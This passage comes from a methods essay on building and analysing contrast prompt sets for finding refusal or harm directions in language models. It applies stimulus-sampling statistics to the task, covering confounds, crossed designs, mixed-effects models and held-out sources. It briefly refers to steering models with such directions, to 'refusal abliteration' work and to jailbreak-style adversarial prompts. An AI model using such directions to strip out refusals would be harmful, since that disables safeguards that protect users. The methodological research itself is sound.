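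Their main example is research on child witnesses. Some studies found that mock jurors believed children less than adults, some found the opposite, and others found no difference. Researchers usually filmed one child and one adult, or occasionally two, giving the same scripted testimony. In 1989, Wells, Turtle and Luus used 14 eight-year-olds, 14 twelve-year-olds and 14 adults, and had seven people judge each witness. Credibility varied far more within each age group than between groups, and a randomly chosen eight-year-old had about an even chance of seeming more credible than a randomly chosen adult. The earlier results therefore mostly reflected which child and which adult the researchers happened to film.

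Using two examples of each doesn't help much. Suppose children and adults are equally credible on average. Two children and two adults can rank in six equally likely patterns, and in two of these both members of one group beat both members of the other. The researcher therefore has a one in three chance of seeing a clean but false difference. With $m$ examples per category, the chance is

$$\frac{2\,(m!)^2}{(2m)!},$$

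which is 10% for three examples and 2.9% for four.

When the two arms of a contrast set come from different datasets, each dataset counts as one example, however many prompts it contains. Arditi and colleagues fitted their direction on three harmful datasets and one harmless one. If the average scores of the four datasets differed only by chance, the harmless one would still fall outside the range of the other three half the time. A gap in scores between the harmful and harmless datasets would therefore be weak evidence that the direction tracks harm, though their steering results are a different kind of evidence.

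The difference can also come out backwards, which Wells and Windschitl call a diametrical error. In their illustration, adults are more credible than children on average, but the two groups' ranges overlap by about half. A researcher who picks one adult and one child will get a child who is more credible than the adult 10.7% of the time. With 71% overlap, this happens nearly 23% of the time. Recruiting more jurors makes the problem worse, because the wrong result becomes statistically significant. A large effect doesn't rule out the error either, because an unusually convincing child and an unusually unconvincing adult would produce one.

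Wells and Windschitl also tested whether psychologists notice the problem. They described a made-up study to faculty members in which one man and one woman asked strangers for directions. Fewer than 15% mentioned that the study needed more men and women when the description called the two "the male accomplice" and "the female accomplice", compared with 63% when it called them Frank Miller and Judy Tendore. Interpretability researchers could similarly name their results after the prompts they used. Readers of a paper about "the AdvBench-minus-Alpaca direction" would probably ask about the prompts sooner than readers of one about "the refusal direction".

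### Every source should supply both arms

Suppose that harm adds a vector $c$ to a prompt's activation, and that datasets A and B add vectors $a$ and $b$, which stand for everything peculiar to each dataset. If all the harmful prompts come from A and all the harmless ones from B, the difference in means is

$$d = c + a - b.$$

No analysis of these prompts can separate $c$ from $a - b$, because for any vector $v$, replacing $c$ with $c + v$ and $a$ with $a - v$ leaves the predicted activations unchanged. Adding a dataset variable to a regression doesn't help, because that variable would have the same values as the label.

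If each dataset instead supplies half of each arm, then

$$d = \left(c + \frac{a+b}{2}\right) - \frac{a+b}{2} = c.$$

Each source has to supply the same share of the harmful prompts as of the harmless ones. If A supplies 90% of the harmful prompts and 10% of the harmless ones, and B supplies the rest, then $d = c + 0.8\,(a-b)$, so the direction still contains 80% of the difference between the sources.

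The cancellation also works only if a dataset's quirks are the same in its harmful and harmless halves. If volunteers wrote the harmful prompts and a language model wrote the harmless ones, the differences between the two sources will not cancel, so researchers need to check how each half was made.

XSTest, OR-Bench, WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak all contain both harmful and harmless prompts. AdvBench and Alpaca each contain only one kind, but a researcher could write harmless requests in the style of AdvBench or harmful ones in the style of Alpaca. The harmful and harmless prompts would then have different authors, so the person or model that writes the new prompts should also reword the original ones.

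### Other features that can differ between the arms

Features other than the source can also correlate with the label. The next table lists some of them and a way to handle each.

| Feature | How to keep it from following the label |
|---|---|
| Topic | Use equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts on every topic |
| Sentence form | Include questions and instructions equally in both arms |
| Length | Match prompts for length and report any remaining gap |
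| Language | Use one language, or translate both arms in the same way |
| System prompt | Run both arms with the same system prompts |
| Refusal | Record whether the model refuses each prompt, in both arms |

It is best to cross the most important features, which means including every combination of them. A set that crosses harm with sentence form has equal numbers of harmful questions, harmful instructions, harmless questions and harmless instructions. Sentence form then can't contribute to the average difference between the arms the way style did in the earlier algebra. The researcher can also check whether harm makes the same difference in questions as in instructions, which is impossible if all the harmful prompts are instructions.

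Crossing every feature soon becomes impractical. Two labels, eight topics, two sentence forms, four sources, three languages and two system prompts make 768 combinations. Researchers do better to cross the few features that seem most likely to matter, hold some of the others constant, and narrow their claim to match. For example, an experiment entirely in English can still support a claim about English prompts.

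Refusal needs separate treatment because it depends on the model's response, so the researcher can't assign it. The harmful requests a model answers may be milder or better disguised than the ones it refuses. Balancing the four combinations of harm and refusal can therefore introduce other differences between the groups, and the same prompts would fall into different groups with another model. After sorting the prompts, the researcher should check again that the groups match in topic and wording.

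### Mix-and-match and stimulus plots

Simonsohn, Montealegre and Evangelidis argue in *Stimulus Sampling Reimagined* (2025) that the main reason to vary stimuli is to make sure that an effect has the cause the researchers propose. Varied stimuli are less likely to all share a confound, and a confound is easier to spot when it affects only some of them. Most statistical work on stimuli follows Clark and asks instead whether a result would hold for stimuli that the researchers didn't use, which the three consider the wrong priority.

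Methods papers that focus on generalization often recommend using dozens or hundreds of stimuli. But Simonsohn (2025), in the blog post *Stimulus Plots*, says that five to ten well-chosen stimuli can be more than enough in many situations.

The paper proposes choosing stimuli with a procedure called Mix-and-Match. Researchers divide the possible stimuli into groups, sample from each group in a way that others can reproduce, and describe the procedure on a standard disclosure form. For a contrast set, this could mean listing the topics and sources in advance, writing down the rule for including a prompt, and having a program draw prompts at random within each combination of topic and source. Publishing the rule and the program's random seed would let another team draw a second set in the same way.

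A stimulus plot shows the effect for each stimulus, sorted from largest to smallest, next to the spread that chance would produce if every stimulus had the same true effect. Simonsohn applies it to a study of when people think it acceptable to reveal someone else's secret wrongdoing. The study used 20 pairs of short stories, with the wrongdoing intentional in one story and unintentional in the other. On average, participants found it more acceptable to reveal intentional acts (3.20 compared with 2.55), but nearly half the pairs showed no effect. The largest effect came from a pair about a man who injured himself, on purpose or by accident. Participants may have wanted to reveal his secret to get him help, which is not the reason the study proposed.

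An average near zero can be just as misleading, because opposite effects cancel out. In a study of power posing, participants chose Black partners about equally often whether the partner's pose was expansive (22%) or constrictive (23%), and the paper concluded that pose made no difference. But the stimulus plot shows a significant effect for about half the individual partners, some in each direction. One partner was chosen 47% of the time in one pose and 13% in the other.

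The plot would work for contrast prompts too, with one effect per topic or source. Suppose a set has eight topics, each with 40 harmful and 40 harmless prompts, and every prompt has a score along some direction. Even if harm raised the score equally on every topic, the eight differences between the harmful and harmless averages would vary by chance. They would typically range from about 0.3 standard deviations below their average to 0.3 above it, where the standard deviation is that of scores among prompts of the same kind. A topic far outside that range is worth checking. Some of its prompts might be mislabelled, or the direction might respond to something that is common only in that topic.

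Five to ten stimuli can be enough to expose a confound, but a developer needs a broader sample to predict how a monitor will perform on future traffic. Prompts are much easier to get than human participants, so there is little reason to stop at ten. Independent sources are scarce, so the advice to choose a few carefully applies to them.

### Matched pairs or varied prompts?

Wells and Windschitl accept matching as an alternative when researchers can't sample many stimuli. They praise a study of media violence that compared violent film scenes with non-violent ones matched on many other features. The equivalent for prompts is to pair each harmful request with a harmless one that has nearly the same topic, length and wording. XSTest does this with its questions about killing a process and killing a person.

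Researchers can match the two sets item by item or only as a whole. *Item-Wise and Distribution-Wise Matching* (2020) demonstrates item-wise matching with photographs of faces, pairing each man's face with a woman's that is similar in width and within a year of it in age. In distribution-wise matching, the two groups only need similar ages and widths overall.

A difference in means doesn't depend on which prompts are paired, because the average of the pair differences equals the difference between the two averages. If length adds a fixed amount per word, equal average lengths are enough to cancel its effect. Matching prompts one by one helps when the effect of one feature depends on another. Suppose the long prompts in the harmful arm are all about fraud, and the long prompts in the harmless arm are all about cooking. The arms could have the same average length and the same number of prompts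 on each topic, but only the harmful arm would contain long fraud prompts.

Pairs also have drawbacks. Some harmful requests have no natural harmless counterpart, so a set made only of pairs leaves them out. Matching can also remove part of the signal the researcher is looking for. If a model represents every request about hacking as slightly harmful, harmless hacking prompts will already contain some of its representation of harm, and subtracting them will leave a smaller difference. Petrov (2026) found that topic-matched harmless prompts worked worse than generic ones in one experiment on a small model, reported in *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration*.

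Whether the subtraction is a mistake depends on the claim. Suspicion of a whole topic would be part of the concept in a claim about why the model refuses, but it would be a confound in a claim about distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones on the same topic.

Pairing can also give a false impression of variety. *LinkedOut* (Simonsohn, 2025) describes a field experiment in which economists sent over 30,000 connection requests from about 400 fictitious LinkedIn profiles of young men. They made 197 Black–White pairs of profile photos by generating a face with AI and then editing it into a twin of another race. People accepted requests from the White profiles 3 percentage points more often. The estimated effects for individual pairs ranged from 25 points in favour of the White photo to 17 points in favour of the Black one, but chance would produce about that much spread even if every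 pair had the same true effect.

This uniformity surprised Simonsohn, who expected at least a few of the 197 men to look unusually attractive or untrustworthy. It arose because the men in the photographs looked so alike that they could almost have been the same person. The experiment had 197 pairs of image files but perhaps only a few meaningfully different pairs of faces. If the nearly identical White faces also looked slightly friendlier, all 197 pairs would share that confound.

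A language model asked to write a thousand pairs of harmful and harmless prompts may write a thousand slight variations of one pair. Reading fifty pairs at random would catch the worst cases of this repetition.

Matching and variety work well together because matching applies within each pair and variety applies across pairs. A harmful request and its partner can share a topic, length and sentence form, while the next pair differs in topic, form and author. The differences within pairs then contain few known confounds, and those that remain are less likely to point the same way in every pair. Matching alone isn't enough. In the earlier calculation from Noël's framings, two probes built from matched pairs agreed far better when each used many framings than when each repeated one.

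### Checking whether two arms match

Researchers often test whether the two arms differ significantly in length or word frequency, and treat them as matched if the p-value is above 0.05. Sassenhagen and Alday (2016), in *A common misapplication of statistical inference*, explain why this doesn't work. They surveyed issues of *Brain & Language* from 2011 to 2013 and found 86 articles that reported known properties of their stimuli or participants. In 58 of these, researchers ran significance tests on those properties, and in 47 of the 58 they took a non-significant result to mean that the groups matched.

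A significance test on a small contrast set often misses real differences between harmful and harmless prompts. If the harmful prompts are half a standard deviation longer, a test with 20 prompts of each kind will detect the difference only about a third of the time. With 5,000 of each kind, a difference of 0.04 standard deviations is significant even though it is probably too small to matter.

The test is also unsuitable because it is meant for drawing conclusions about the wider populations the prompts came from. The researcher needs to know about these particular prompts, whose lengths are known exactly and can be compared directly. If the harmful prompts average 19 words and the harmless ones 14, the contrast set has an average gap of five words, whatever the test result.

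How much a gap in a feature matters depends on the size of the gap multiplied by the feature's effect on the activations, as in the earlier algebra for style. Sassenhagen and Alday recommend matching the two sets as closely as is practical, reporting averages and spreads instead of p-values, and including the remaining differences in the final analysis.

Matching by hand also brings back a danger of selecting controlled subsets, which is that researchers have a lot of freedom in choosing items. *Stimulus Selection As a Researcher Degree of Freedom* (Strand, Liben-Nowell and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated this danger with data on spoken-word recognition. Fixing a selection rule before anyone looks at activations removes much of this freedom.

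### How sampling biases a difference in means

Drawing prompts at random doesn't solve the problem either. *AI-assisted design and analysis of experiments with unstructured treatments* (Ben-Michael and Branson, 2026) studies experiments in which people read texts with or without some attribute, such as profanity. Random samples of social media posts with and without profanity will also differ in topic, because people swear more about some topics than others. A carefully controlled set can remove this difference, but it may not resemble real posts.

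Suppose contrast prompts about weapons score 6 when harmless and 8 when harmful, while those about relationships score 1 when harmless and 5 when harmful. Harm then adds 2 points for weapons and 4 for relationships.

| Share of prompts about weapons | Harmful mean | Harmless mean | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of harmful, 20% of harmless | 7.4 | 2.0 | 5.4 |
| 50% of both | 6.5 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
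| 10% of both | 5.3 | 1.5 | 3.8 |

The first difference is larger than the effect of harm on either topic because much of it comes from the topics themselves. The other two are not confounded by topic, but they differ from each other because they weight the two harm effects differently. If a tenth of the prompts a monitor will process are about weapons, the relevant figure is 3.8, and the balanced set underestimates it.

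Ben-Michael and Branson trace the bias of a difference in means to three mismatches. In a contrast set, the prompts in the two arms can differ from each other, the experiment's prompts can differ from those the claim is about, and the prompts chosen on a topic can differ from those that normally occur on it. The third mismatch can arise even when the topics are balanced, for example if a researcher includes the right share of weapons prompts but picks only the most lurid ones. Ben-Michael and Branson's method chooses the sampling probabilities to keep the combined bias small.

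They also show that researchers cannot match two texts on every feature, because the text itself determines whether it has the attribute, and identical texts would share it. A researcher therefore has to choose which features to match. When the attribute is harm, the resulting effect includes both harm and any unmatched features that tend to accompany it.

### A design with 640 prompts

A moderately sized contrast set could cross eight topics, two sentence forms, four sources and two labels, with five items in each combination:

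$$8 \times 2 \times 4 \times 2 \times 5 = 640.$$

The topics might include fraud, weapons, drugs and harassment, and the forms would be questions and instructions. Two of the sources could be existing datasets that contain both harmful and harmless prompts. People could write the third set for the experiment, and a language model could write the fourth. Each arm has 320 prompts, with 80 from each source and 40 on each topic. Within each combination of topic, form and source, every harmful prompt has a harmless partner of similar length.

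Existing datasets won't fill every combination, so the researcher will have to write some prompts or reword others. Putting each request in both forms would halve the number of requests needed, but would leave only 320 different requests in the set. Both versions of a request would also have to be in the same split, either fitting or testing, or the probe would be tested on requests that were used to fit it.

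For testing, the researcher sets aside one whole source and two whole topics. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* argues that a replication should use new but comparable stimuli as well as new participants. Testing on the held-out source and topics is a small version of such a replication within the same experiment.

| Test prompts | Topics | Sources | Number |
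|---|---|---|---|
| New items only | Six used in fitting | Three used in fitting | 72 |
| New topics | Two held out | Three used in fitting | 120 |
| New source | Six used in fitting | One held out | 120 |
| New topics and new source | Two held out | One held out | 40 |

The remaining 288 prompts are for fitting the direction. If accuracy were 95% on new items, 93% on new topics and 70% on the new source, the direction would seem to depend much more on who wrote the prompts than on their subject. A random split of all 640 prompts would have hidden this, because every source and topic would have appeared in both the fitting and test sets. The AUROC for the new source would also be needed, because accuracy can fall when only the threshold has shifted.

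Forty prompts is a small test set, but the researcher can repeat the procedure for each combination of the four sources and four topic pairs. After these 16 rounds, every prompt has been in the hardest test exactly once. The rounds share most of their fitting prompts, so they aren't independent experiments.

The same 640 prompts can test all three kinds of generalization. To test whether different prompts give the same direction, the researcher computes one direction per source and compares all six pairs. The four directions would be more alike because their sources share the same topics, so a stricter comparison would use four topics from one source and the other four from another. The researcher can compare neurons in the same way, using IoU. To test steering, the researcher computes a direction from three sources, steers the model with it, and counts refusals on prompts from the fourth.

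Suppose that all these tests went well. The next table shows how far the design would support various claims.

| Claim | Support from the design |
|---|---|
| The result isn't due to an average difference in topic, sentence form or source | Strong, because both arms have the same mix |
| It holds for questions and for instructions | Strong, since the set includes both |
| It holds for other topics | Moderate, if a stated rule picked the eight topics |
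| It holds for prompts from other sources | Weak, with only four sources |
| It holds for role-play, other languages or other system prompts | None |
| The direction represents harm and not refusal | None, without further prompts |

Four sources are a small sample, even if they all agree. If a direction's effect were equally likely to go either way in each source, all four would agree by chance one time in eight. Adding more sources would strengthen the claim that the effect holds in new sources much more than adding items to the existing ones.

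The last row is a limitation of any contrast set in which the model refuses most prompts in one arm and answers most in the other. If the model refused 90% of the harmful prompts and 5% of the harmless ones, there would be 32 answered harmful prompts and 16 refused harmless ones. With 32 combinations of topic and source, each combination would have at most one of each on average, which is too few to separate harm from refusal while keeping topic and source balanced. The researcher would need to find more such prompts separately for each model.

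### WildJailbreak as a partial model

WildJailbreak already has part of this structure, since it supplies both arms and crosses harm with style (plain or adversarial). Karlekar and colleagues deliberately used this to create a misleading link between harm and style. A researcher could instead remove the link by drawing 125 prompts from each of the four groups, which would give both arms of the 500-prompt set the same mix of styles.

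A single dataset with four balanced groups still can't show whether a direction works on prompts from elsewhere. Karlekar and colleagues had to use WildGuard to test that. Balancing the groups also doesn't balance the topics within them, so a researcher would have to label and count the topics. Adversarial style varies too. If the harmful adversarial prompts used more role-play and the harmless ones used more hypothetical scenarios, the two groups would still differ in style.

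Refusal could also vary with style. Adversarial prompts are written to get past a model's refusals, so the model may answer more of the harmful adversarial prompts than the harmful plain ones. If harm then appears differently in the activations for the two styles, the difference might come from refusal. Recording the model's response to each prompt would help check this.

WildJailbreak would be a good first source for a design like the 640-prompt one, but with style in place of sentence form. The other three sources would also need harmful and harmless prompts in both styles.

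## How should results from contrast prompts be analysed?

A carefully built contrast set can still give a misleading result if the researcher analyses its prompts as if they were independent. Suppose a researcher tests a direction on five sources that were not used to fit it. Each source supplies 200 prompts, half of them harmful. The direction correctly classifies 98%, 95%, 60%, 97% and 50% of each source's prompts, respectively, for an average of 80%.

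The usual formula treats all 1,000 prompts as independent and gives a margin of error of

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{1000}} = 0.025,$$

so the result is 80 ± 2.5%. The researcher could instead treat the five sources as the sample. Their accuracies have a standard deviation of 23.1 points, and with only five values the multiplier rises from 1.96 to 2.78. The margin is then

$$2.78 \times \frac{23.1}{\sqrt{5}} \approx 29,$$

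and the result is 80 ± 29%.

The narrow margin is about right for a claim about only these five sources, and the wide margin is for a claim about sources in general.

The wide interval runs from 51% to 109%, but accuracy cannot exceed 100%. The formula ignores this limit and assumes errors are symmetric around the average. A logistic model avoids the problem by using the log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which can be any number. The five accuracies become 3.89, 2.94, 0.41, 3.48 and 0. The same calculation on these values gives an interval from −0.10 to 4.39, or 47% to 99% in accuracy. The centre moves from 80% to 90% because it now describes a typical source instead of the average over sources.

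Both intervals are for the centre of the distribution of sources, and the next source could fall well outside them. On the log-odds scale, a 95% prediction interval for one new source runs from about 3% to almost 100%, so the five results are little help in predicting it. The researcher would learn more by finding out what the two bad sources have in common, and by checking their AUROC to see whether only the threshold is wrong.

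### Effective sample size

Prompts from one source tend to succeed or fail together, so each of them adds less information than an independent prompt would. The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures how strong this tendency is. It is the share of the total variance that lies between sources. For $N$ prompts in equal groups of $m$, the effective sample size is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\,\text{ICC}}.$$

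In the example, the ICC is about 0.31, so the 1,000 prompts provide about as much information as 16 independent ones. The next table covers other designs with the same ICC.

| Sources | Prompts per source | Total prompts | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 100 | 14.5 |
| 5 | 200 | 1,000 | 16.0 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 10,000 | 16.1 |
| 50 | 20 | 1,000 | 145 |

With five sources, the first 100 prompts provide nearly all the information the researcher will ever get about the average accuracy.

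Sampled replies also form groups, as when a researcher running a steering experiment might sample 50 replies to each prompt and count the refusals. In *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, Lin (2026) distinguishes the unit of observation, which is the single reply, from the experimental unit, which is the smallest thing sampled or manipulated independently. Confusing the two can make meaningless differences look real. In *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli*, Frossard and Renaud (2020) imagine laboratories that sort their pictures by whether the file size in bytes is odd or even. With enough participants and an analysis that ignores the variation between pictures, nearly every laboratory would find a significant difference in reaction times, half of them in each direction.

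Treating replies to the same prompt as independent can make an irrelevant difference between prompts look significant. For example, a researcher could sort prompts by whether they have an odd or even number of characters, which should have no bearing on refusal. If replies to the same prompt have an intraclass correlation of 0.3 and there are 50 replies per prompt, a test that treats all replies as independent would still find a significant difference in refusal about 62% of the time.

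### A mixed-effects model for scores

A mixed-effects model uses every prompt and estimates the variation between sources and framings in the same regression. In *Parsimonious Mixed Models*, Bates, Kliegl and colleagues (2015) credit Baayen, Davidson and Bates (2008) with the first major introduction of such models for experiments that sample both people and words.

Let $Y_{psf}$ be the score, along some direction, of request $p$ from source $s$ in framing $f$. Let $X_p$ be +0.5 for a harmful request and −0.5 for a harmless one. Then

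$$Y_{psf} = \beta_0 + S_{0s} + F_{0f} + R_p + (\beta_1 + S_{1s} + F_{1f})\,X_p + \varepsilon_{psf}.$$

In lme4, a widely used package for the statistics language R, the formula is

```
score ~ harm + (1 + harm | source) + (1 + harm | framing) + (1 | request)
```

Each part corresponds to a term in the equation:

- `harm` is the fixed effect $\beta_1$, the average difference between harmful and harmless requests. It is fixed because the claim concerns exactly these two categories.
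- The `1` in `(1 + harm | source)` is the random intercept $S_{0s}$. It allows all of a source's prompts to score higher or lower than average.
- The `harm` in the same brackets is the random slope $S_{1s}$. It allows harm to raise the score more in some sources than in others.
- `(1 + harm | framing)` does the same for framings, with $F_{0f}$ and $F_{1f}$.
- `(1 | request)` is $R_p$, the tendency of one request to score high or low in every framing. If each request appears in only one framing, this term has to go, because the data can't separate it from the leftover noise $\varepsilon$.

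A study of several language models adds the term `(1 + harm | model)` to the regression formula, which lets the baseline score and the effect of harm vary between models. The scores need to be put on a common scale first, because activations differ in size between models. For a yes-or-no outcome such as refusal, the same formula is used in a mixed-effects logistic regression.

Suppose harmless prompts average 3 and harmful ones 8 in source A, while in source B they average 6 and 11. The two sources have different intercepts but the same slope, because harm adds 5 points in both. In source C the averages are 3 and 4, so the slope is only 1. When every source supplies equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, differences in intercept cancel out of the estimated effect of harm, but differences in slope remain, so the estimate depends on which sources the researcher chose.

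If all the harmful prompts come from AdvBench and all the harmless ones from Alpaca, the statistical model can't estimate a separate effect of harmfulness for each source, because neither source supplies both kinds of prompt.

Intercepts still matter for a monitor with a single threshold. Suppose that in each of two sources the harmful prompts score 2 standard deviations above the harmless ones, which gives an AUROC of 0.92. If every prompt in the second source scores 3 standard deviations higher than its counterpart in the first, the AUROC for the pooled prompts is only 0.77. The effect of harm is the same in both sources, so the drop comes entirely from the difference in intercepts. Researchers should therefore report the AUROC for each source as well as for the pooled prompts.

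### Crossed and nested factors

Two factors are crossed if every level of one occurs with every level of the other, and nested if each level of one occurs with only one level of the other. *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* classifies designs in psychology this way because the distinction determines which random effects a model can contain.

In a well-built contrast set, source is crossed with harm, meaning that each source supplies both harmful and harmless requests. Requests are nested in harm because each one is either harmful or harmless. The effect of harm on a single request's score is therefore undefined, so the formula gives requests an intercept but no slope. A matched pair contains both a harmful and a harmless request, so if the prompts come in pairs and each pair appears in several framings, the last term can become `(1 + harm | pair)`.

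Framings can be crossed with harm or nested within it. They are crossed if a researcher puts every request into both a plain framing and a role-play framing. In Noël's experiment the framings themselves signalled the property of interest, so each one was nested in a single arm. A model of those scores could include an intercept for each framing but no slope, and variation between framings would directly affect the estimated difference between the arms.

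The software determines crossing and nesting from the labels in the data, so if the seventh prompts from two sources are both labelled "7", it will treat them as the same prompt.

### The dispute over random slopes

Barr and colleagues argue that hypotheses should be tested with a "maximal" model, one that contains every random intercept and slope the design allows. They simulated experiments with 24 participants and 12 or 24 items in which the treatment had no effect on average but its effect varied between people and between items. When every item appeared in both conditions, models with only random intercepts gave a significant result 44% to 50% of the time, compared with about 6% for maximal models and an intended rate of 5%.

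Including random intercepts without random slopes was worse than ignoring items, since a by-subjects test that ignored them had a false-positive rate of only 14% to 18%. The intercepts make the test more sensitive by removing some of the noise, but the test still doesn't account for differences caused by variation in slopes.

Frossard and Renaud describe a published study that linked preferences for different make-up on photographs of faces to hormone levels. The researchers later retracted the paper solely because their model had random intercepts but no random slopes, which seriously changed the significance of the main result.

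However, the maximal model can reduce the power to detect a real effect. Matuschek, Kliegl and colleagues (2015), in *Balancing Type I Error and Power in Linear Mixed Models*, simulated 50 people responding to 20 items, with an effect that was the same for every person and item. The maximal model detected the effect 36.4% of the time, compared with 45.5% for a model with random intercepts only. Its false-positive rate was 3.0%, lower than intended. They then let the effect vary and chose the random effects by how well each model fitted the data. When the variation was small, this procedure had more power than the maximal model and a similar false-positive rate.

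Bates and colleagues add that many experiments have too little data for a maximal model. They reanalysed an experiment with three two-level factors, 56 people and 32 items, for which the maximal model estimates 72 variances and correlations for people and items. The software returned reasonable-looking estimates, but the data supported only about half of the dimensions that the model assumed. A much simpler model led to the same conclusions about the experimental effects.

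The number of parameters also grows quickly in contrast sets. If a researcher crosses harm with sentence form and lets each source have its own intercept, two slopes and an interaction, the model has ten variances and covariances to estimate across sources, but the design with 640 prompts has only four sources.

When a model is too complex for the data, the software may fail to converge, meaning that it doesn't settle on an answer. It may also report a singular fit, in which a variance is estimated as zero or a correlation as exactly 1 or −1. A model can fail to converge even when the slopes do vary, although some researchers take these problems as a sign that they don't. In *Mixed Effects Models are Sometimes Terrible*, Eager and Roy (2017) simulated data in which every slope varied and fitted models with exactly the right structure. The R package lme4 seldom failed to converge when the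 data were close to balanced, but it failed much more often when people contributed different numbers of observations and some conditions were rarer than others. Bayesian models, which add prior assumptions about the size of each effect, removed nearly all of these failures.

Researchers have chosen random effects in different ways. *ManyBabies 3*, an infant experiment run in many laboratories, started with a complex model and, when it didn't converge, removed the theoretically less important random effects first. *Asymmetrical cross–linguistic semantic activation in Portuguese–English–Chinese trilinguals* left out all random slopes because 24 items per translation direction gave singular fits. Leaving out all random slopes is riskier if the effect varies between items, since Barr and colleagues found their highest false-positive rates in models without them.

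For contrast prompts, the random slope of harm by source should be the last random effect removed, because it shows how much the effect of harm varies between sources, which is what the researcher most needs to know. A non-significant slope from five sources is very weak evidence that the effect is constant. The correlation between intercepts and slopes can be removed first. In simulations by Barr and colleagues, likelihood-ratio tests had a false-positive rate of about 6% with or without it. In lme4, the double bar in `(1 + harm || source)` removes the correlation, but only if `harm` is coded as a number.

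### When there are only four or five sources

A mixed-effects model estimates the variance between sources from one value per source. *Fixed or random?*, a simulation study from ecology, found that such estimates are biased towards zero with fewer than five groups and become reasonably stable with five or more. If the estimate is zero, the model treats prompts from the same source as independent, and the margin of error shrinks to about the 2.5% in the opening example.

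*Should I use fixed effects or random effects* (Gomes, 2022) found in simulations that three groups were often enough to estimate a fixed effect well, even though the variance between groups was underestimated. But the effect was the same in every simulated group, and the model had only random intercepts. In a contrast set, the effect can differ between sources, which is a harder problem, so this result isn't much help.

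With so few sources, the safest analysis is also the simplest. The researcher computes the difference between harmful and harmless scores within each source, lists these differences, and treats them as the whole sample. Suppose that four sources give differences of 3.1, 2.6, 3.4 and 0.9. The average is 2.5, the standard deviation is 1.12, and the 95% interval is

$$2.5 \pm 3.18 \times \frac{1.12}{\sqrt{4}} = 2.5 \pm 1.8.$$

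Lin notes that averaging within groups first is equivalent to a multilevel model when the groups are the same size, so the researcher loses little by averaging. With four sources, the average difference must be at least 1.6 times the standard deviation between sources to be significant. The minimum falls to 1.2 times with five sources and 0.7 times with ten.

Another option is to make source a fixed effect, with the formula `score ~ harm * source`. This model gives a separate effect of harm for each source and doesn't need to estimate the variance between sources. However, *A brief introduction to mixed effects modelling and multi-model inference in ecology* explains that a model with fixed effects for groups can't make predictions for a new group.

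Resampling does not make up for having few sources. A cluster bootstrap repeatedly draws whole sources at random with replacement, recalculates the result each time and reports the range of the middle 95% of results. For the five accuracies in the opening example, it gives about 61% to 97%, much narrower than the 47% to 99% interval from the log-odds. Lin recommends the cluster bootstrap as a check on other methods, but not as the remedy for having few groups.

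The same limits apply to language models when the claim is about models in general. Lin advises treating comparisons of fewer than five independent models as descriptions of those models only.

### A ceiling on power

The power of a test is its chance of detecting an effect that exists. Researchers usually raise it by collecting more data, but more prompts from the same sources can raise it only so far. Let $\tau^2$ be the variance of the effect of harm between sources, $\sigma^2$ the variance of scores among prompts of the same kind within a source, $k$ the number of sources and $N$ the number of prompts, divided equally. The variance of the estimated effect is

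$$\frac{\tau^2}{k} + \frac{4\sigma^2}{N}.$$

Adding prompts reduces only the second term, as it does for an arm's mean score. Psychology studies with thousands of participants but only a handful of stimuli have the same problem.

The table gives the highest statistical power a researcher can reach with unlimited prompts, assuming the average effect equals its standard deviation between sources.

| Number of sources | Maximum power |
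|---|---|
| 4 | 29% |
| 5 | 40% |
| 10 | 80% |
| 20 | 99% |

A researcher with four sources could therefore write a million prompts and still miss the effect about seven times in ten. The maximum chance of detecting the effect is higher when it varies less between sources. If the average effect is twice its standard deviation between sources, five sources can detect it up to 91% of the time. Researchers can estimate this ratio from a pilot study with a few prompts from each of many sources, then decide whether to look for more sources or write more prompts.

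### Comparing the directions themselves

The models so far use one number per prompt, such as a score. The direction is fixed in these models, so they can't show whether other sources would have produced a different one. To test that, the researcher has to recompute the direction from different sources.

The researcher first computes a separate direction from each source's harmful and harmless prompts. Five sources give five directions and ten pairwise cosines. The researcher also needs cosines within each source, because two directions can differ just from having too few prompts. To get these, the researcher randomly splits a source's prompts in half, computes a direction from each half, takes the cosine between the two, and repeats this for many splits. If cosines are high within sources and low across them, the sources lead to different directions. If both are low, the researcher needs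 more prompts before drawing a conclusion.

The cosines within sources can also be used to correct for noise. Each half has only half the prompts, so its direction is noisier than the one from the whole source. If the average cosine between halves is $r$, two full-sized samples from the same source should have a cosine of about

$$\frac{2r}{1+r}.$$

With $r = 0.80$ this is 0.89. If the directions from two such sources have a cosine of 0.40, unlimited prompts would raise it only to about 0.40/0.89 = 0.45. Most of the disagreement would therefore come from differences between the sources.

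The ten cosines aren't independent, because they share sources. To measure the uncertainty of the pooled direction, the researcher can repeatedly resample whole sources, keeping all the prompts from each source drawn, and recompute the direction each time. Resampling individual prompts would keep all five sources in nearly every sample and make the direction look far too stable.

Resampling sources still overstates how well researchers who chose their sources independently would agree, because each source appears in about two thirds of the samples. A stricter comparison splits the sources into two groups with none in common. Five sources can be split into groups of two and three in ten ways, and the researcher can report the cosine between the two groups' directions for each split.

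As with framings, directions should agree more closely when each is pooled over more sources. If directions from single sources have similar lengths and an average pairwise cosine of 0.40, two directions that are each pooled over five sources, with no sources in common, should have a cosine of about 0.77. Testing this prediction would take ten sources, and few studies of refusal have used that many.

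### Choosing a layer

Researchers usually try many layers and report the best one, which exaggerates the result because the best layer is selected partly for its random error. Suppose 28 layers are equally good and their measured accuracies have independent errors with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest measured accuracy will be about 4 points above the true value on average. Neighbouring layers give similar results, so the exaggeration is smaller in practice, but it grows if the researcher also chooses the token, threshold or steering strength that gives the best result.

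Testing on new prompts from the same sources removes this luck, but a layer that represents the quirks of those sources well would keep its advantage. Leave-one-source-out testing deals with both problems:

1. Set one source aside.
2. Use the remaining sources to choose the layer, token and threshold. To do this, leave out each of them in turn, fit a direction at every layer on the others, and keep the layer that does best on average on the sources left out.
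3. Fit the direction again at that layer, using all the remaining sources.
4. Test it once on the source set aside in the first step.
5. Repeat with each source set aside in turn.

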